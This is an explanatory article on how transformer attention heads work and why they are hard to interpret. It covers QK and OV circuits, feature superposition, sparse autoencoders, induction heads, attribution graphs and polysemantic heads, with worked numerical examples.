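# How attention in transformers relates to polysemanticity and superposition

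## Background: attention layers, features and superposition

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence of tokens, which in a language model are words or pieces of words. Nearly all of today's large language models are transformers. A transformer alternates between attention layers, which move information from one token position to another, and multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which transform the vector at each position separately. An attention layer consists of several heads that run in parallel, and each head computes its result from four weight matrices by a short formula. Anyone with the weights can calculate exactly what a head does on a given text, but researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer trained networks into parts a person can understand, still often cannot say why a head attends to one word rather than another, or what the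 head is for.

Discussions of this difficulty often borrow two terms from the study of single neurons. A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. A network holds features in superposition if it represents more properties of its input than it has dimensions. It is less clear how far either idea applies to attention heads, and the answer depends on details of how a head works.

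### The residual stream

A language model first turns each token into a vector of numbers. Each later layer takes this vector, computes something from it and adds the result to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. At position i it is a vector x_i with d_model entries, from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by one more matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts these scores into predicted probabilities for the next token.

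Because layers only add to the residual stream, x_i at any depth is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. It is also the only channel between layers, and many neurons share it. A single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, the earlier layers contain about 100 neurons for every dimension.

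The residual stream has no privileged basis, which means that its individual coordinates have no special meaning. If you rotated the whole space, and rotated every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, the model would behave identically. MLP neurons form a privileged basis because the layer applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, so it makes sense to ask what a single neuron responds to.

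### One attention head, step by step

In a model that writes text from left to right, an attention head computing its output at position i can use information from positions j up to and including i.

1. The head multiplies the residual stream by three learned matrices. This gives a query q_i = W_Q x_i, a key k_j = W_K x_j and a value v_j = W_V x_j. Each has d_head entries, where d_head, the head dimension, is small, often 64 or 128.
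2. It takes the dot product of the query with each key. The result is the attention score, s_ij = q_i · k_j.
3. It passes the scores through the softmax function, which exponentiates them and divides by their total: A_ij = exp(s_ij) / (exp(s_i1) + … + exp(s_ii)). The resulting weights are positive and sum to 1. Together they make up the attention pattern.
4. It averages the values with those weights: r_i = Σ_j A_ij v_j.
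5. It multiplies the average by an output matrix, o_i = W_O r_i, which brings it back to d_model entries, and adds o_i to the residual stream at position i.

Suppose the scores at the third position of a text are 2, 0 and 0. Their exponentials are about 7.39, 1 and 1, which add up to 9.39, so the attention weights are about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. Most of the head's output therefore comes from the first position. No weight is exactly zero, so even irrelevant positions contribute to the output. The weights depend only on the differences between scores, so a high score means little without the others. For example, scores of 5, 3 and 3 give the same weights as 2, 0 and 0.

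Queries, keys and values are only intermediate quantities. Substituting their definitions leaves two equations:

s_ij = x_iᵀ W_QK x_j, with W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K

o_i = Σ_j A_ij W_OV x_j, with W_OV = W_O W_V

W_QK is the head's QK circuit, which determines its attention scores. W_OV is its OV circuit, which determines what the head writes when it attends to a position. The two circuits share no weights. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this division with a thought experiment in which one runs an attention-only model, stores all its attention patterns, and runs it again with those patterns held fixed. If one ignores layer normalisation, which rescales each vector before it enters a layer, the output of the second run is a linear function of the input tokens, so all of the model's nonlinearity lies in how it computes the patterns.

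Both combined matrices have low rank for their size. Most of the small models that Elhage and colleagues studied had 12 heads with a head dimension of 64, and d_model was 768. W_QK is then a 768-by-768 matrix with nearly 590,000 entries, but its rank is at most 64. The head therefore compares positions along at most 64 dimensions of the residual stream, and anything outside those dimensions doesn't affect the score. The head can also carry at most 64 dimensions of information from one position to another.

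Textbooks usually describe an attention layer as stacking the results of its heads and multiplying the stack by one large output matrix. Splitting that matrix into one block per head shows that the layer's output is the sum of the heads' outputs o_i. Heads in the same layer therefore act independently, and their outputs are combined only by addition.

The equations leave out bias terms, layer normalisation and positional encoding, which varies between models. Most implementations also divide each score by the square root of d_head, which is equivalent to dividing W_Q by that constant.

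### Features and the linear representation hypothesis

To explain why x_iᵀ W_QK x_j is high for one pair of positions and low for another, we need to know what the vectors x_i and x_j represent. This is usually described in terms of features, which are properties of the input that the model represents, such as the text being in French or the current token being inside brackets.

The term "feature" has no agreed definition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three in *Toy Models of Superposition*. The first counts any function of the input as a feature, which lets in arbitrary mixtures such as "cat plus car". The second counts only what humans understand, which excludes anything a network has learned that people have not discovered. They used the third, which defines a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, though they admitted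 that this definition is slightly circular.

The linear representation hypothesis holds that networks represent features as directions in activation space. In symbols,

x ≈ Σ_i z_i u_i

where z_i is the strength of feature i, zero when the feature is absent, and u_i is its direction. The classic illustration comes from word vectors, where subtracting the vector for "man" from "king" and adding "woman" lands near "queen". Even this evidence depends on the test. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, note that one well-known set of word vectors got 75% of such analogies right on an early benchmark and under 30% on a larger one.

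Whether a representation looks linear also depends on the choice of feature. The same survey describes a network trained on moves in the board game Othello. Nanda and colleagues tried to recover the state of the board from it with linear probes, which are classifiers that use a weighted sum of the network's activations. Probes that distinguished black discs from white ones reached 62 to 75% accuracy, while probes that distinguished "my disc" from "your disc" reached 99%. Someone who had tried only the colours might have concluded that the network stored the board nonlinearly.

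Some features seem to be nonlinear. Researchers have found that the language models GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week and the months of the year in circles. Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, that all features are directions, from a weak version, that some are. The circles are evidence against the strong version, and the weak version is so loose that it is hard to see what would refute it. A substantial share of the papers in the survey assume linearity to justify their methods and do not test it. Most of the work on superposition depends on the hypothesis, which is best treated as a productive assumption with known exceptions.

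### Feature superposition in a toy model

A space of d dimensions can hold only d directions at right angles to each other, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with d. In feature superposition, a network uses such slightly overlapping directions to represent more sparse features than it has dimensions.

The toy model of Elhage and colleagues from 2022 is about the smallest network in which one can watch this happen. Its input is an artificial vector z of n feature values. Each value is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise falls at random between 0 and 1. The network compresses z into a vector h with only m dimensions, fewer than n, and then reconstructs it:

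h = W z, z′ = ReLU(Wᵀ h + b)

The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero. Column i of W is the direction u_i that the network assigns to feature i. Training minimises the squared error (z_i − z′_i)², summed over all features and weighted by each feature's importance I_i.

With five features of differing importance and two dimensions, the number of features the network kept depended on their sparsity. When the features were dense, the network gave each of the two most important ones its own dimension and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity, it kept four features in two pairs, with the members of each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon. Without the ReLU, the network kept only the m most important features at every level of sparsity.

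Sharing dimensions has a price. To read feature i out of h, the network takes the dot product of h with u_i, and this gives

u_i · h = z_i ‖u_i‖² + Σ_{j≠i} z_j (u_i · u_j)

The sum on the right is interference. Every other active feature adds its strength times the dot product of its direction and the direction being read. In a regular pentagon of unit vectors, neighbouring directions have a dot product of 0.31 and the others −0.81. If a single feature is active at strength 1, its two neighbours read 0.31 when they should read 0, and the remaining two read −0.81. The ReLU sets the negative readings to 0, and a slightly negative bias b can push the small positive ones below zero so that the ReLU removes them too. The linear version has no ReLU, so all interference adds to the error, and the benefit of representing an extra feature never outweighs the interference it adds.

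Sparsity matters because interference does damage mainly when features are active together. Suppose a network has one dimension for two equally important features, each active with probability p = 1 − S. If it stores one feature and always outputs the average for the other, the expected error is p/3 − p²/4. If it stores them in opposite directions with zero bias, errors occur only when both are active, and the expected error is p²/3. At p = 1 the errors are 0.08 and 0.33, so dedicating the dimension to one feature is much better. At p = 0.1 they are 0.031 and 0.003, so sharing the dimension reduces the error by a factor of about nine. The two errors are equal at p = 4/7, and sharing is better below that.

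Elhage and colleagues mapped this choice by training networks at many combinations of sparsity and relative importance. The extra feature was either dropped, stored in superposition, or given its own dimension, and the outcome switched abruptly from one region of the map to the next, which they describe as a phase change. They also warned that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". The features in the toy model are independent and known in advance, and the network's only task is to reconstruct them. The experiment shows that ordinary training can produce superposition under conditions that plausibly resemble language, where most properties are absent from most tokens.

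*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) starts by separating two ideas that often share a name. The first is that an activation is a weighted sum of feature directions u_i. The second is that each feature can be read back with a single dot product, using a probe vector p_i. The probe p_i need not equal u_i, so the interference of feature j with feature i is p_i · u_j. Two features can therefore have heavily overlapping directions and still be perfectly readable, provided that each probe is at right angles to the other feature's direction. When there are more features than dimensions, these interference terms cannot all be zero.

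They proved that if at most k of m features are active at a time, a number of dimensions proportional to k² log m is enough for linear reading with a small fixed error, and that nearly that many are necessary. If any decoding method is allowed, about k log(m/k) dimensions are enough. In both cases, the required number of dimensions grows only logarithmically with the total number of features. It grows faster with the number active at once, roughly linearly if any decoding method is allowed and roughly quadratically for linear reading. A head computes its queries, keys and values with linear maps, so the bound for linear reading is the relevant one for what it can pick out of the residual stream.

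### Polysemantic neurons and heads

A neuron or an attention head is polysemantic if it takes part in several unrelated functions. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in an image classifier that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Superposition would cause polysemanticity, since a layer with more features than neurons cannot give each feature its own neuron, but polysemanticity can also arise without superposition. A layer of two neurons can represent two features without superposition, yet if the feature directions lie at an angle to the neuron axes, both neurons respond to both features, as a diagram in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based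 Language Models* (2024) shows. *Towards Monosemanticity* gives another example, with one neuron that either fires or does not, and four equally common features that never occur together and each predict a different next token. The prediction loss is ¾ ln 3 (about 0.8) if the neuron fires for only one feature and ln 2 (about 0.7) if it fires for two, so training favours the polysemantic neuron.

### Sparse autoencoders, transcoders and L0

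If superposition has mixed the features in an activation, one can try to separate them after the model is trained. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that approximates an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) uses c = ReLU(M x + b) for the strengths of the dictionary features and x̂ = Mᵀ c for the reconstruction. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁, the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the sum of the strengths, which drives most of them to zero. Bricken and colleagues used an SAE to decompose a layer of 512 neurons into 4,096 features, most of them much easier to interpret than the neurons. They left open whether a model is really composed of such features or they are a convenient description after the fact.

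A transcoder has the same form as an SAE but a different training target. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained transcoders to predict an MLP layer's output from its input, so that a transcoder could replace the layer. A transcoder therefore approximates a step of computation, whereas an SAE describes what is present at one point in the network. In a blind comparison on the language model Pythia-410M, Dunefsky et al. judged 41 of 50 transcoder features and 38 of 50 SAE features interpretable, a difference too small to rank the methods.

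The standard measure of sparsity for both tools is L0, the average number of dictionary features active on a token. A dictionary with an L0 of 20 gives a sparser explanation than one with an L0 of 100, but the comparison is useful only if both have the same reconstruction error, because accepting a worse reconstruction can lower L0.

### Shared dimensions and shared heads

Feature superposition is the claim that features share the dimensions of a vector. It applies to the residual stream that a head reads and to the head's own queries, keys and values. Researchers have also proposed attention superposition, which concerns heads rather than vectors. An attention feature is one elementary act of moving information, combining a condition on where to attend with what to move. The hypothesis is that a model carries out more attention features than it has heads by spreading them over shared heads.

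Features can share dimensions without attention features being split across heads, and the reverse is also possible. For example, a model could split one attention feature among three heads even if every feature had its own dimension. If each head instead carried out exactly one attention feature, the heads could still be moving information between residual streams in which feature directions overlap. Finding thousands of features in a layer's activations with an SAE is therefore evidence about shared dimensions, but it doesn't show how attention features are divided among the heads.

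## Why attention is called opaque

The complaint that attention is opaque can refer to any of four things. Take the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". Suppose that at the second "Aunt" one of the model's heads puts most of its attention on "Sally". One can then ask:

- where the head attends, here and on other texts
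- why it attends to "Sally" rather than to "sad" or "visiting"
- what information it moves from "Sally" to "Aunt"
- whether this head is the right thing to study, or only a fragment of something that several heads do together

Only a head's attention pattern, which shows where it attends, can be read off directly. Running the model produces this pattern as a grid of numbers, with one row for each query position. *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (2026) calls these grids "a direct view of how tokens interact" and lists some recognisable shapes, such as diagonals for heads that continue repeated sequences and vertical stripes for heads that attend to rare tokens.

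The grid of attention weights can mislead, because a weight is only a share of the head's attention, and the amount of information that moves also depends on the length of the value vector. Elhage and colleagues noticed that heads sometimes attend to a default token when nothing in the text matches, and that this token's value vector is small. If a head puts a weight of 0.9 on a default token whose value vector has length 0.1, and a weight of 0.1 on a word whose value vector has length 5, the word contributes 0.5 to the output and the default token only 0.09. Elhage and colleagues therefore multiplied each weight by the length of the value vector before plotting it.

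### What the circuits framework explains

The most influential attempt to answer the "why" and "what" questions is the 2021 framework of Elhage and colleagues, which divides each head into a QK circuit and an OV circuit. They began with models small enough to write out in full. A model with no attention layers can only use the current token to predict the next one, so the best it can learn is which words tend to follow which. Adding one attention layer, and no MLP layers, adds one term for each head h:

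logits_i = W_U e_i + Σ_h Σ_j A^h_ij W_U W_OV^h e_j

Here e_j is the vector for the token at position j, and W_U is the matrix that turns the residual stream into logits, the scores for the vocabulary. Each head's attention scores come from e_iᵀ W_QK^h e_j, so two tables describe the head completely. One gives the attention score for every pair of tokens, and the other gives each attended token's effect on the logit of every possible next token.

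An entry from each table together make a skip-trigram, a rule of the form "A earlier, B now, so predict C". For example, if "keep" came earlier and the current word is "in", the model raises the probability of "mind". Many of the rules Elhage and colleagues found were copying rules, in which C is the same token as A. By their summary statistic, which they considered imperfect, 10 of the 12 heads in one model mostly copied.

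The two tables also explain some odd mistakes. Suppose a head has learned both "keep in mind" and "keep at bay". Its QK circuit makes both "in" and "at" attend to "keep", and its OV circuit then raises the probability of both "mind" and "bay". The OV circuit has no access to the current word, so the head also makes "keep in bay" and "keep at mind" more likely. Elhage and colleagues often saw such errors in their one-layer models.

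With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each table has 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues compared their understanding of the one-layer model to knowing how to query a large database. No part of the algorithm is mysterious, but nobody can hold all of it in their head.

### Composition and the induction mechanism

In a model with two attention layers, heads in the second layer can read the output of heads in the first. Elhage and colleagues call this composition and distinguish three kinds. The earlier head affects the later head's queries in Q-composition, its keys in K-composition, and its values in V-composition.

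When two heads combine through V-composition, the result acts like another head. If the two heads have patterns A¹ and A² and OV circuits W_OV¹ and W_OV², the combination has the pattern A²A¹ and the OV circuit W_OV² W_OV¹. For example, two heads that each attend to the previous token combine into a "virtual" head that attends two tokens back. Q- and K-composition can't be reduced to such a product because they change where the later head attends.

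The best-known example of composition is the induction head, which continues a sequence that has appeared before. In its simplest form, the mechanism needs two heads. In the "Aunt Sally" text they work as follows:

1. A head in the first layer attends from each token to the one before it. At "Sally" it attends to "Aunt".
2. Its OV circuit writes into the residual stream at "Sally" that the preceding token was "Aunt".
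3. At the second "Aunt", the induction head in the second layer computes a query from the current token.
4. At "Sally", the induction head computes a key from what the first head wrote there. The query and the key both encode "Aunt", so their dot product is large.
5. The induction head attends to "Sally", and its OV circuit raises the probability of "Sally" as the next token.

The algebra shows where the match comes from. Suppose the first head attends only to the previous token, and call its OV circuit W_prev. Leaving out other heads, the residual stream at position j after the first layer is x_j = e_j + W_prev e_{j−1}. If the query uses only the current token e_i, the induction head's score is

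s_ij = e_iᵀ W_QK e_j + e_iᵀ W_QK W_prev e_{j−1}

The second term compares the current token with the token before position j. If the matrix W_QK W_prev gives a large result whenever the two tokens are the same, the head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. This is K-composition, because the earlier head affects the result only through the key.

Elhage and colleagues tested this account on a sequence of random tokens, repeated three times. Knowing which words usually follow which doesn't help predict such a sequence, but the induction heads still attended where the account predicted. The matrices that should match tokens and copy them also had the expected eigenvalues. Removing the virtual heads' contribution in the same model changed the loss only slightly.

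Induction takes at least two heads, but it can involve more. A software bug had distorted the original diagram of which heads compose, and the corrected version shows that two of the induction heads also use a head that attends to the last several tokens. In larger models, induction heads can also match tokens that aren't identical. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, found that the relevant heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku combined a general tendency to attend to names with a more specific tendency to attend to names of aunts and uncles.

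The induction mechanism also helps clarify an older dispute over whether attention weights explain a model's output. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) recounts that attention seemed interpretable because, unlike the hidden state of a recurrent network, it gives an explicit map from token to token. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace argued that the weights often disagreed with other measures of which words mattered, and that very different weights could produce the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that the answer depends on what one expects of an explanation, and that a model's own weights can be meaningful even if alternative weights exist. A recent survey, *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026), still treats the question as open. For attention-only models, Elhage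 and colleagues answer more specifically that patterns are easy to interpret when heads act alone but can mislead when heads compose. An induction head's pattern correctly shows that the model predicted "Sally" because it attended to "Sally". The earlier head's pattern shows that "Sally" attended to "Aunt", but not that the later prediction depends on this.

### Positions compete for attention

The QK circuit determines every score, but each attention weight depends on all the scores. In the earlier example, scores of 2, 0 and 0 gave the first position a weight of 0.79. If the text contains a fourth token, also with a score of 2, the exponentials add up to 16.78 and the first position's weight falls to 0.44. A fourth token with a score of 5 would reduce it to 0.05. The weight changes even though the first token and the query stay the same, so explaining why a head attends to one token also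 requires explaining the scores of the others.

This competition undermines the claim that a one-layer attention-only transformer is mathematically equivalent to a model of adjacent word pairs plus several skip-trigram models, and a small counterexample disproves it. Some readers inferred this equivalence from Elhage and colleagues, who wrote that the transformer could be understood as that combination of models.

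Suppose every text has three characters and the model must predict the fourth. The first is A or B, the second is C or D, and the third is always Q. The correct answers are:

| Text | Next character |
|---|---|
| A C Q | T |
| A D Q | F |
| B C Q | F |
| B D Q | T |

A set of skip-trigrams gives each earlier character a fixed effect on the prediction. Let a, b, c and d be the amounts by which A, B, C and D favour T over F when the current character is Q. The first and last rows require a + c > 0 and b + d > 0, so a + b + c + d must be positive. The middle rows require a + d < 0 and b + c < 0, so the same sum must be negative. No numbers satisfy both conditions, even with a constant added for Q.

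A transformer with one layer and two heads can solve the problem. Suppose the first head's attention scores from Q are 10 for B, 5 for C and D, and 0 for A and Q. Its OV circuit favours T when the head attends to C and F when it attends to D, and writes nothing for the other characters. If the text starts with A, about 99% of the attention goes to C or D, and the head writes the correct answer. If the text starts with B, about 99% goes to B, and the head writes almost nothing. The second head puts little attention on C and D after an A, and favours the opposite answers after a B. The effect of C therefore depends on what came before it, which no fixed set of skip-trigrams allows.

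Defenders of the framework reply that skip-trigrams compete. They compare the entries in a head's tables to the binding affinities of proteins. A protein may have a real tendency to bind to another even though a third, with a higher affinity, sometimes blocks it. They add that "independent" skip-trigram models meant that heads are independent of one another, not that the rules within a head are. Elhage and colleagues had also noted in passing that the attention pattern depends on all the source tokens.

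Both sides accept the mathematics but disagree about whether knowing all the weights of such a model means understanding what each weight does. Imagine a head that predicts related nouns in news articles. In Python code, the same head attends strongly to keywords such as "def" and writes nothing. Someone who looked only at the entries for nouns would expect the head to be active in code as well. To find out that it isn't, they would need to know which tokens tend to appear together, which depends on the data rather than the weights. But an explanation that relies on the usual data may fail on unusual inputs, which are often the ones people most want explained. Informal checks on trained one-layer language models suggest that skip-trigrams and adjacent pairs describe them only moderately well.

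More recent methods can account for the competition directly. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) start from one head attending to one position and look for the earlier components that caused it. They write W_QK as a sum of paired query and key directions, and treat each earlier component's output along each direction as a candidate cause. They estimate how much each candidate affects the attention weight after softmax, and remove the most important ones until the weight drops below a threshold.

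An earlier version of Franco and colleagues' method used a linear approximation in place of the softmax. They compared the two versions on a task in which the model has to work out who received something, as in "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". On Google's Gemma-2 2B model, the average graph of causes had 688 components and 7,086 connections with the earlier version, and 87 components and 215 connections with the new one. The new version also defined its candidates more narrowly, so its better treatment of competition may account for only part of the reduction.

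They then used a language model to write a short description of each cause, and tested whether it was a better fit for examples that strongly activated the cause than for random ones. The descriptions passed for 63% of the causes in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. This is a weak test, because a vague description can pass if it beats chance. The pass rate was also lowest in the largest of the three models. Still, these results suggest that researchers can now at least partly explain why a head attends where it does.

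### Depth, normalisation and position

The framework is exact for attention-only models of any depth, but the number of terms soon becomes unmanageable. A model with 12 layers of 12 heads has 9,504 virtual heads made from two heads in different layers, and 380,160 made from three. At each layer, information can pass through any of the 12 heads or skip the layer, so there are 13¹² routes through the model, about 23 trillion. Elhage and colleagues could neglect virtual heads in their two-layer model, but they suspected that virtual heads might matter much more in larger models. Kamath and colleagues ran into the same growth when they tried to work out which heads carried information between features several layers apart.

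Real language models also have MLP layers, which hold about two thirds of the parameters in a standard transformer. Because these layers are nonlinear, holding the attention patterns fixed no longer makes the whole model linear. The input to a head in a later layer depends on the outputs of all earlier MLP layers, so a simple table over pairs of tokens can't describe the head's QK circuit.

Layer normalisation introduces a further dependence. It subtracts the average from each residual stream vector, divides by the standard deviation σ, and applies a fixed scaling and shift. Everything except the division can be folded into the neighbouring weight matrices. Leaving out the shift, the score becomes

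s_ij = x_iᵀ W_QK x_j / (σ_i σ_j)

Each σ depends on everything in the residual stream at that position, so a feature's contribution to the score can shrink because an unrelated feature has become stronger. Elhage and colleagues handle this by treating the division as a variable rescaling of everything that passes through the layer, but this makes it hard to compare the importance of routes through different layers.

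Many current models also use rotary position encodings, which rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on its position. This makes the score depend on the distance between the two tokens as well as on their content. Suppose a two-dimensional query and key have length 1 and point in the same direction before rotation. If the rotation is half a radian per position, their dot product is 1 at distance 0, about 0.07 at distance 3 and about −0.99 at distance 6. Actual models use many rotations at different speeds.

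With rotary encodings, the matrix that connects x_i and x_j changes with the distance between them, so a head no longer has a single W_QK in the original sense. Franco and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, moving the rotations and any bias terms into the token vectors recovers a single matrix for each head, though the transformed vectors then depend on position. Kamath and colleagues left position out of their account of induction in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but noted that it probably matters when a text mentions several people with titles, since a name should then attend to the nearest title.

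### What frozen attention patterns leave out

Some of the most detailed studies of language models have held attention patterns fixed because they are so hard to explain. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced attribution graphs, which show how the features active on a particular text contribute to one another and to the model's output. To build these graphs, the researchers replaced the MLP layers with transcoders, whose features are easier to interpret than neurons.

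They wanted each feature's activity to be a simple sum of contributions from earlier ones. Transcoders take care of the nonlinearity in the MLP layers, but the attention patterns and the division in layer normalisation remain nonlinear. Ameisen and colleagues recorded both while running the original model and treated them as constants. Suppose an earlier feature with strength a writes in direction v at position j, and a later feature reads direction r at position i. The direct contribution through one head is then

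a × A_ij × rᵀ W_OV v

apart from the normalisation constants. The OV circuit appears in full. The QK circuit has disappeared into the number A_ij, which the graph takes as given.

For the "Aunt Sally" text, the graph therefore shows that the model predicted "Sally" because the word appeared earlier. It leaves out the interesting part of the computation, the match between the two occurrences of "Aunt". Elhage and colleagues had explained this match in a two-layer model more than three years earlier, and Ameisen and colleagues acknowledged that one might see the omission as a step backwards.

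A multiple-choice question shows the problem more clearly. Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked which year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traced the answer back to the letter B and to a feature for tokens that follow it, but it didn't show how the model had identified 1945 as correct. Further investigation found features that respond to correct answers, and interventions showed that these were crucial to the answer. Their role was missing from the graph because they affected the answer by changing where heads attended.

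Ameisen and colleagues reported many cases in which the missing attention patterns made their graphs "essentially useless". For their main case studies, they chose behaviour in which attention was not central. Those studies are therefore good evidence about how a model processes information once it reaches a position, but weak evidence about how attention selects the information to move there.

The graphs also summed the contributions of all the heads that connect two features, so they did not show which heads were responsible. Kamath and colleagues later separated the heads and broke each attention score down into interactions between pairs of features. With their method, researchers still have to look by hand for the competing positions that mattered. The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University instead added interpretable attention units to the graphs as separate nodes. Neuronpedia's *Circuit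 Tracing with Interpretable Attention* offers such graphs for the language model Qwen3-1.7B.

### Which half of a head is opaque?

Researchers disagree about which half of a head is harder to understand. Oskin (2026), in *Legible-by-Construction*, considers the attention pattern already legible, since one can plot and read it, and calls the OV circuit the opaque half. In one of his examples, a conventional 125-million-parameter model continued "It was the best of times, it was the" with "worst". Oskin projected the outputs of individual components onto the vocabulary to see which words they promoted. One MLP unit promoted superlatives and another promoted negative words. The attention heads promoted incoherent tokens, and "worst" ranked below 44,000th among them.

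This shows that one cannot read the heads' outputs as lists of words, but the outputs may still have readable content. Oskin attributes the difficulty to the basis in which people usually read them. He then trained models whose values are readable by design, with one training run for each design.

In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) locate the main difficulty in the query-key half of attention. They argue that researchers lack tools to explain why a model attends to a particular token, because an attention score is a single number that doesn't show how the two tokens interact. In Meta's Llama 3.1-8B Instruct, they studied heads that pick out the items in a list that belong to a requested category, such as fruit. They found a five-dimensional part of the query and key space that encodes five such categories. When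 they swapped this part of the keys between a fruit and an animal, much of the attention moved from one to the other, but not all of it, so something else in the keys must also have affected the scores. Their method also requires the researcher to know in advance which feature to look for.

The two views are partly about different questions. Oskin's claim that the pattern is legible is about where a head attends, while Lee, Belinkov and colleagues ask why it attends there. It is fairer to compare explaining why a head attends to a position with explaining what it moves from there, and the first looks harder. Once the pattern is fixed, the OV circuit is linear, and each feature at the source position contributes separately. The attention score instead multiplies features at one position by features at another. Ameisen and colleagues found on the order of a hundred active features at each position,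 which would give about 10,000 pairs for a single score. The attention weight also depends on the scores of all the other positions.

However, the OV circuit is easier to interpret only if the features are already known. Without a good set of features, its output is a vector with no obvious meaning, which is the problem Oskin describes. Interpreting either circuit requires finding the right features, and the QK circuit adds the problems of pairing and competition.

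Neither half will be fully intelligible if the head is the wrong unit to study. Elhage and colleagues noted that a head might show no sign of a behaviour because another head already performs it, and that models sometimes devote an extra head to the same attention pattern when one head can't carry enough information. When Kamath and colleagues suppressed the "name of aunt or uncle" features to stop Claude 3.5 Haiku from predicting "Sally", they had to intervene on roughly 3 to 10% of its heads. When they held the other heads' attention patterns fixed, fewer than half as many interventions were enough, so they suspected that later heads had been compensating for the changes. Ameisen and colleagues warned that studying each head's QK circuit separately could be misleading if a behaviour is spread over several heads.

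## Attention heads that do several things

Whether a head counts as polysemantic depends partly on whether the observer has noticed what its behaviours have in common. One head in Claude 3.5 Haiku attends from "I'm" to the word that followed an earlier "I'm", and from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". Both are induction, but the first matches a token and the second matches a sound, so the head can appear to have separate jobs for repeated phrases and poetry. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) broke the head's attention scores down into pairs of features. They found that the query at "gleam" encoded an "ee" sound at the end of a line, and the key at the line break encoded a new line after the same sound.

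A head is polysemantic if no single rule covers its behaviour, but failing to find a rule is weak evidence that there isn't one. It is just as easy to mistake a head with several functions for a head with one, because researchers often study a head on text written for a single task, where it may perform only one of its functions. HeadVis, an interactive tool that Luger and colleagues built at Anthropic, instead displays a head's behaviour over a broad sample of text.

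### Telling one job from several

Luger and colleagues' clearest example of a polysemantic head is in an early layer. Researchers had already studied its role in line breaking. It attends from each newline to the previous one, which helps the model compute the width of the current line. On ordinary text, it also attends between pieces of words and numbers that the tokenizer has split, such as from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability" and from "776" to "1" in "1776". These behaviours accounted for most of the examples they looked at.

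The researchers used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, to check whether joining split words and joining split years are a single behaviour. The head's queries, keys and outputs each fell into three separate clusters, one for each behaviour, which made the researchers "fairly confident" that the head is polysemantic. They use PCA to suggest hypotheses, not to test them, because vectors can separate along directions that hardly affect the attention score.

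Even for this head, knowing that a behaviour exists did not mean knowing its rule. When Luger and colleagues varied the year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986, although the tokenizer splits every year from 1000 to 1999 into two tokens. The natural description, that the head joins the halves of a year, is therefore too broad. Neither its attention patterns nor the breakdown into features had revealed this limit.

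By contrast, the head that picks out the right option in multiple-choice questions did the same job in different contexts. It might seem to have many other jobs, because none of the texts on which it was most active contained a multiple-choice question, but its OV circuit always copied content from the attended position. Its QK circuit matched content that the model had marked as relevant with a position that was about to produce such content. This happened in quizzes, sentiment classification and dialogue between two speakers, and PCA showed one continuous cloud.

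Each of these cases involves different features, so it is hard to tell whether the head has one general function or many functions that share a template. The query feature for multiple-choice answers, for example, never appears together with the key feature for sentiment. Luger and colleagues therefore compared features after the head had projected them. Two features with directions u_a and u_b can be almost perpendicular in the residual stream while W_K u_a and W_K u_b point in almost the same direction. The two features then act as nearly the same key. After projection, the features closest to "correct answer" were other markers of relevant content. For the years behaviour of the line-width head, the closest features were all about years.

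The evidence that the answer-selection head has a single function is that neighbouring features had related meanings. Their closeness alone would mean little, because Luger and colleagues used a dictionary of ten million features, too many for a head to keep apart. Among ten million random directions in 64 dimensions, the nearest to any given one has a cosine similarity of about 0.6. The researchers' best guess is that the head is monosemantic, but they had no description of it precise enough to test on new text.

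A third head, from the middle of the model, follows a rule that explains only part of its behavior. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities as being in one country, although one of the five was foreign. In 98% of them, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the country's own. This happens because the head's weights give a country's query an average cosine similarity of −0.47 with the keys of its own cities and about zero with the keys of cities elsewhere, after subtracting the average query and key. In the residual stream, countries and their own cities had a similarity of 0.17, so the head reverses the sign.

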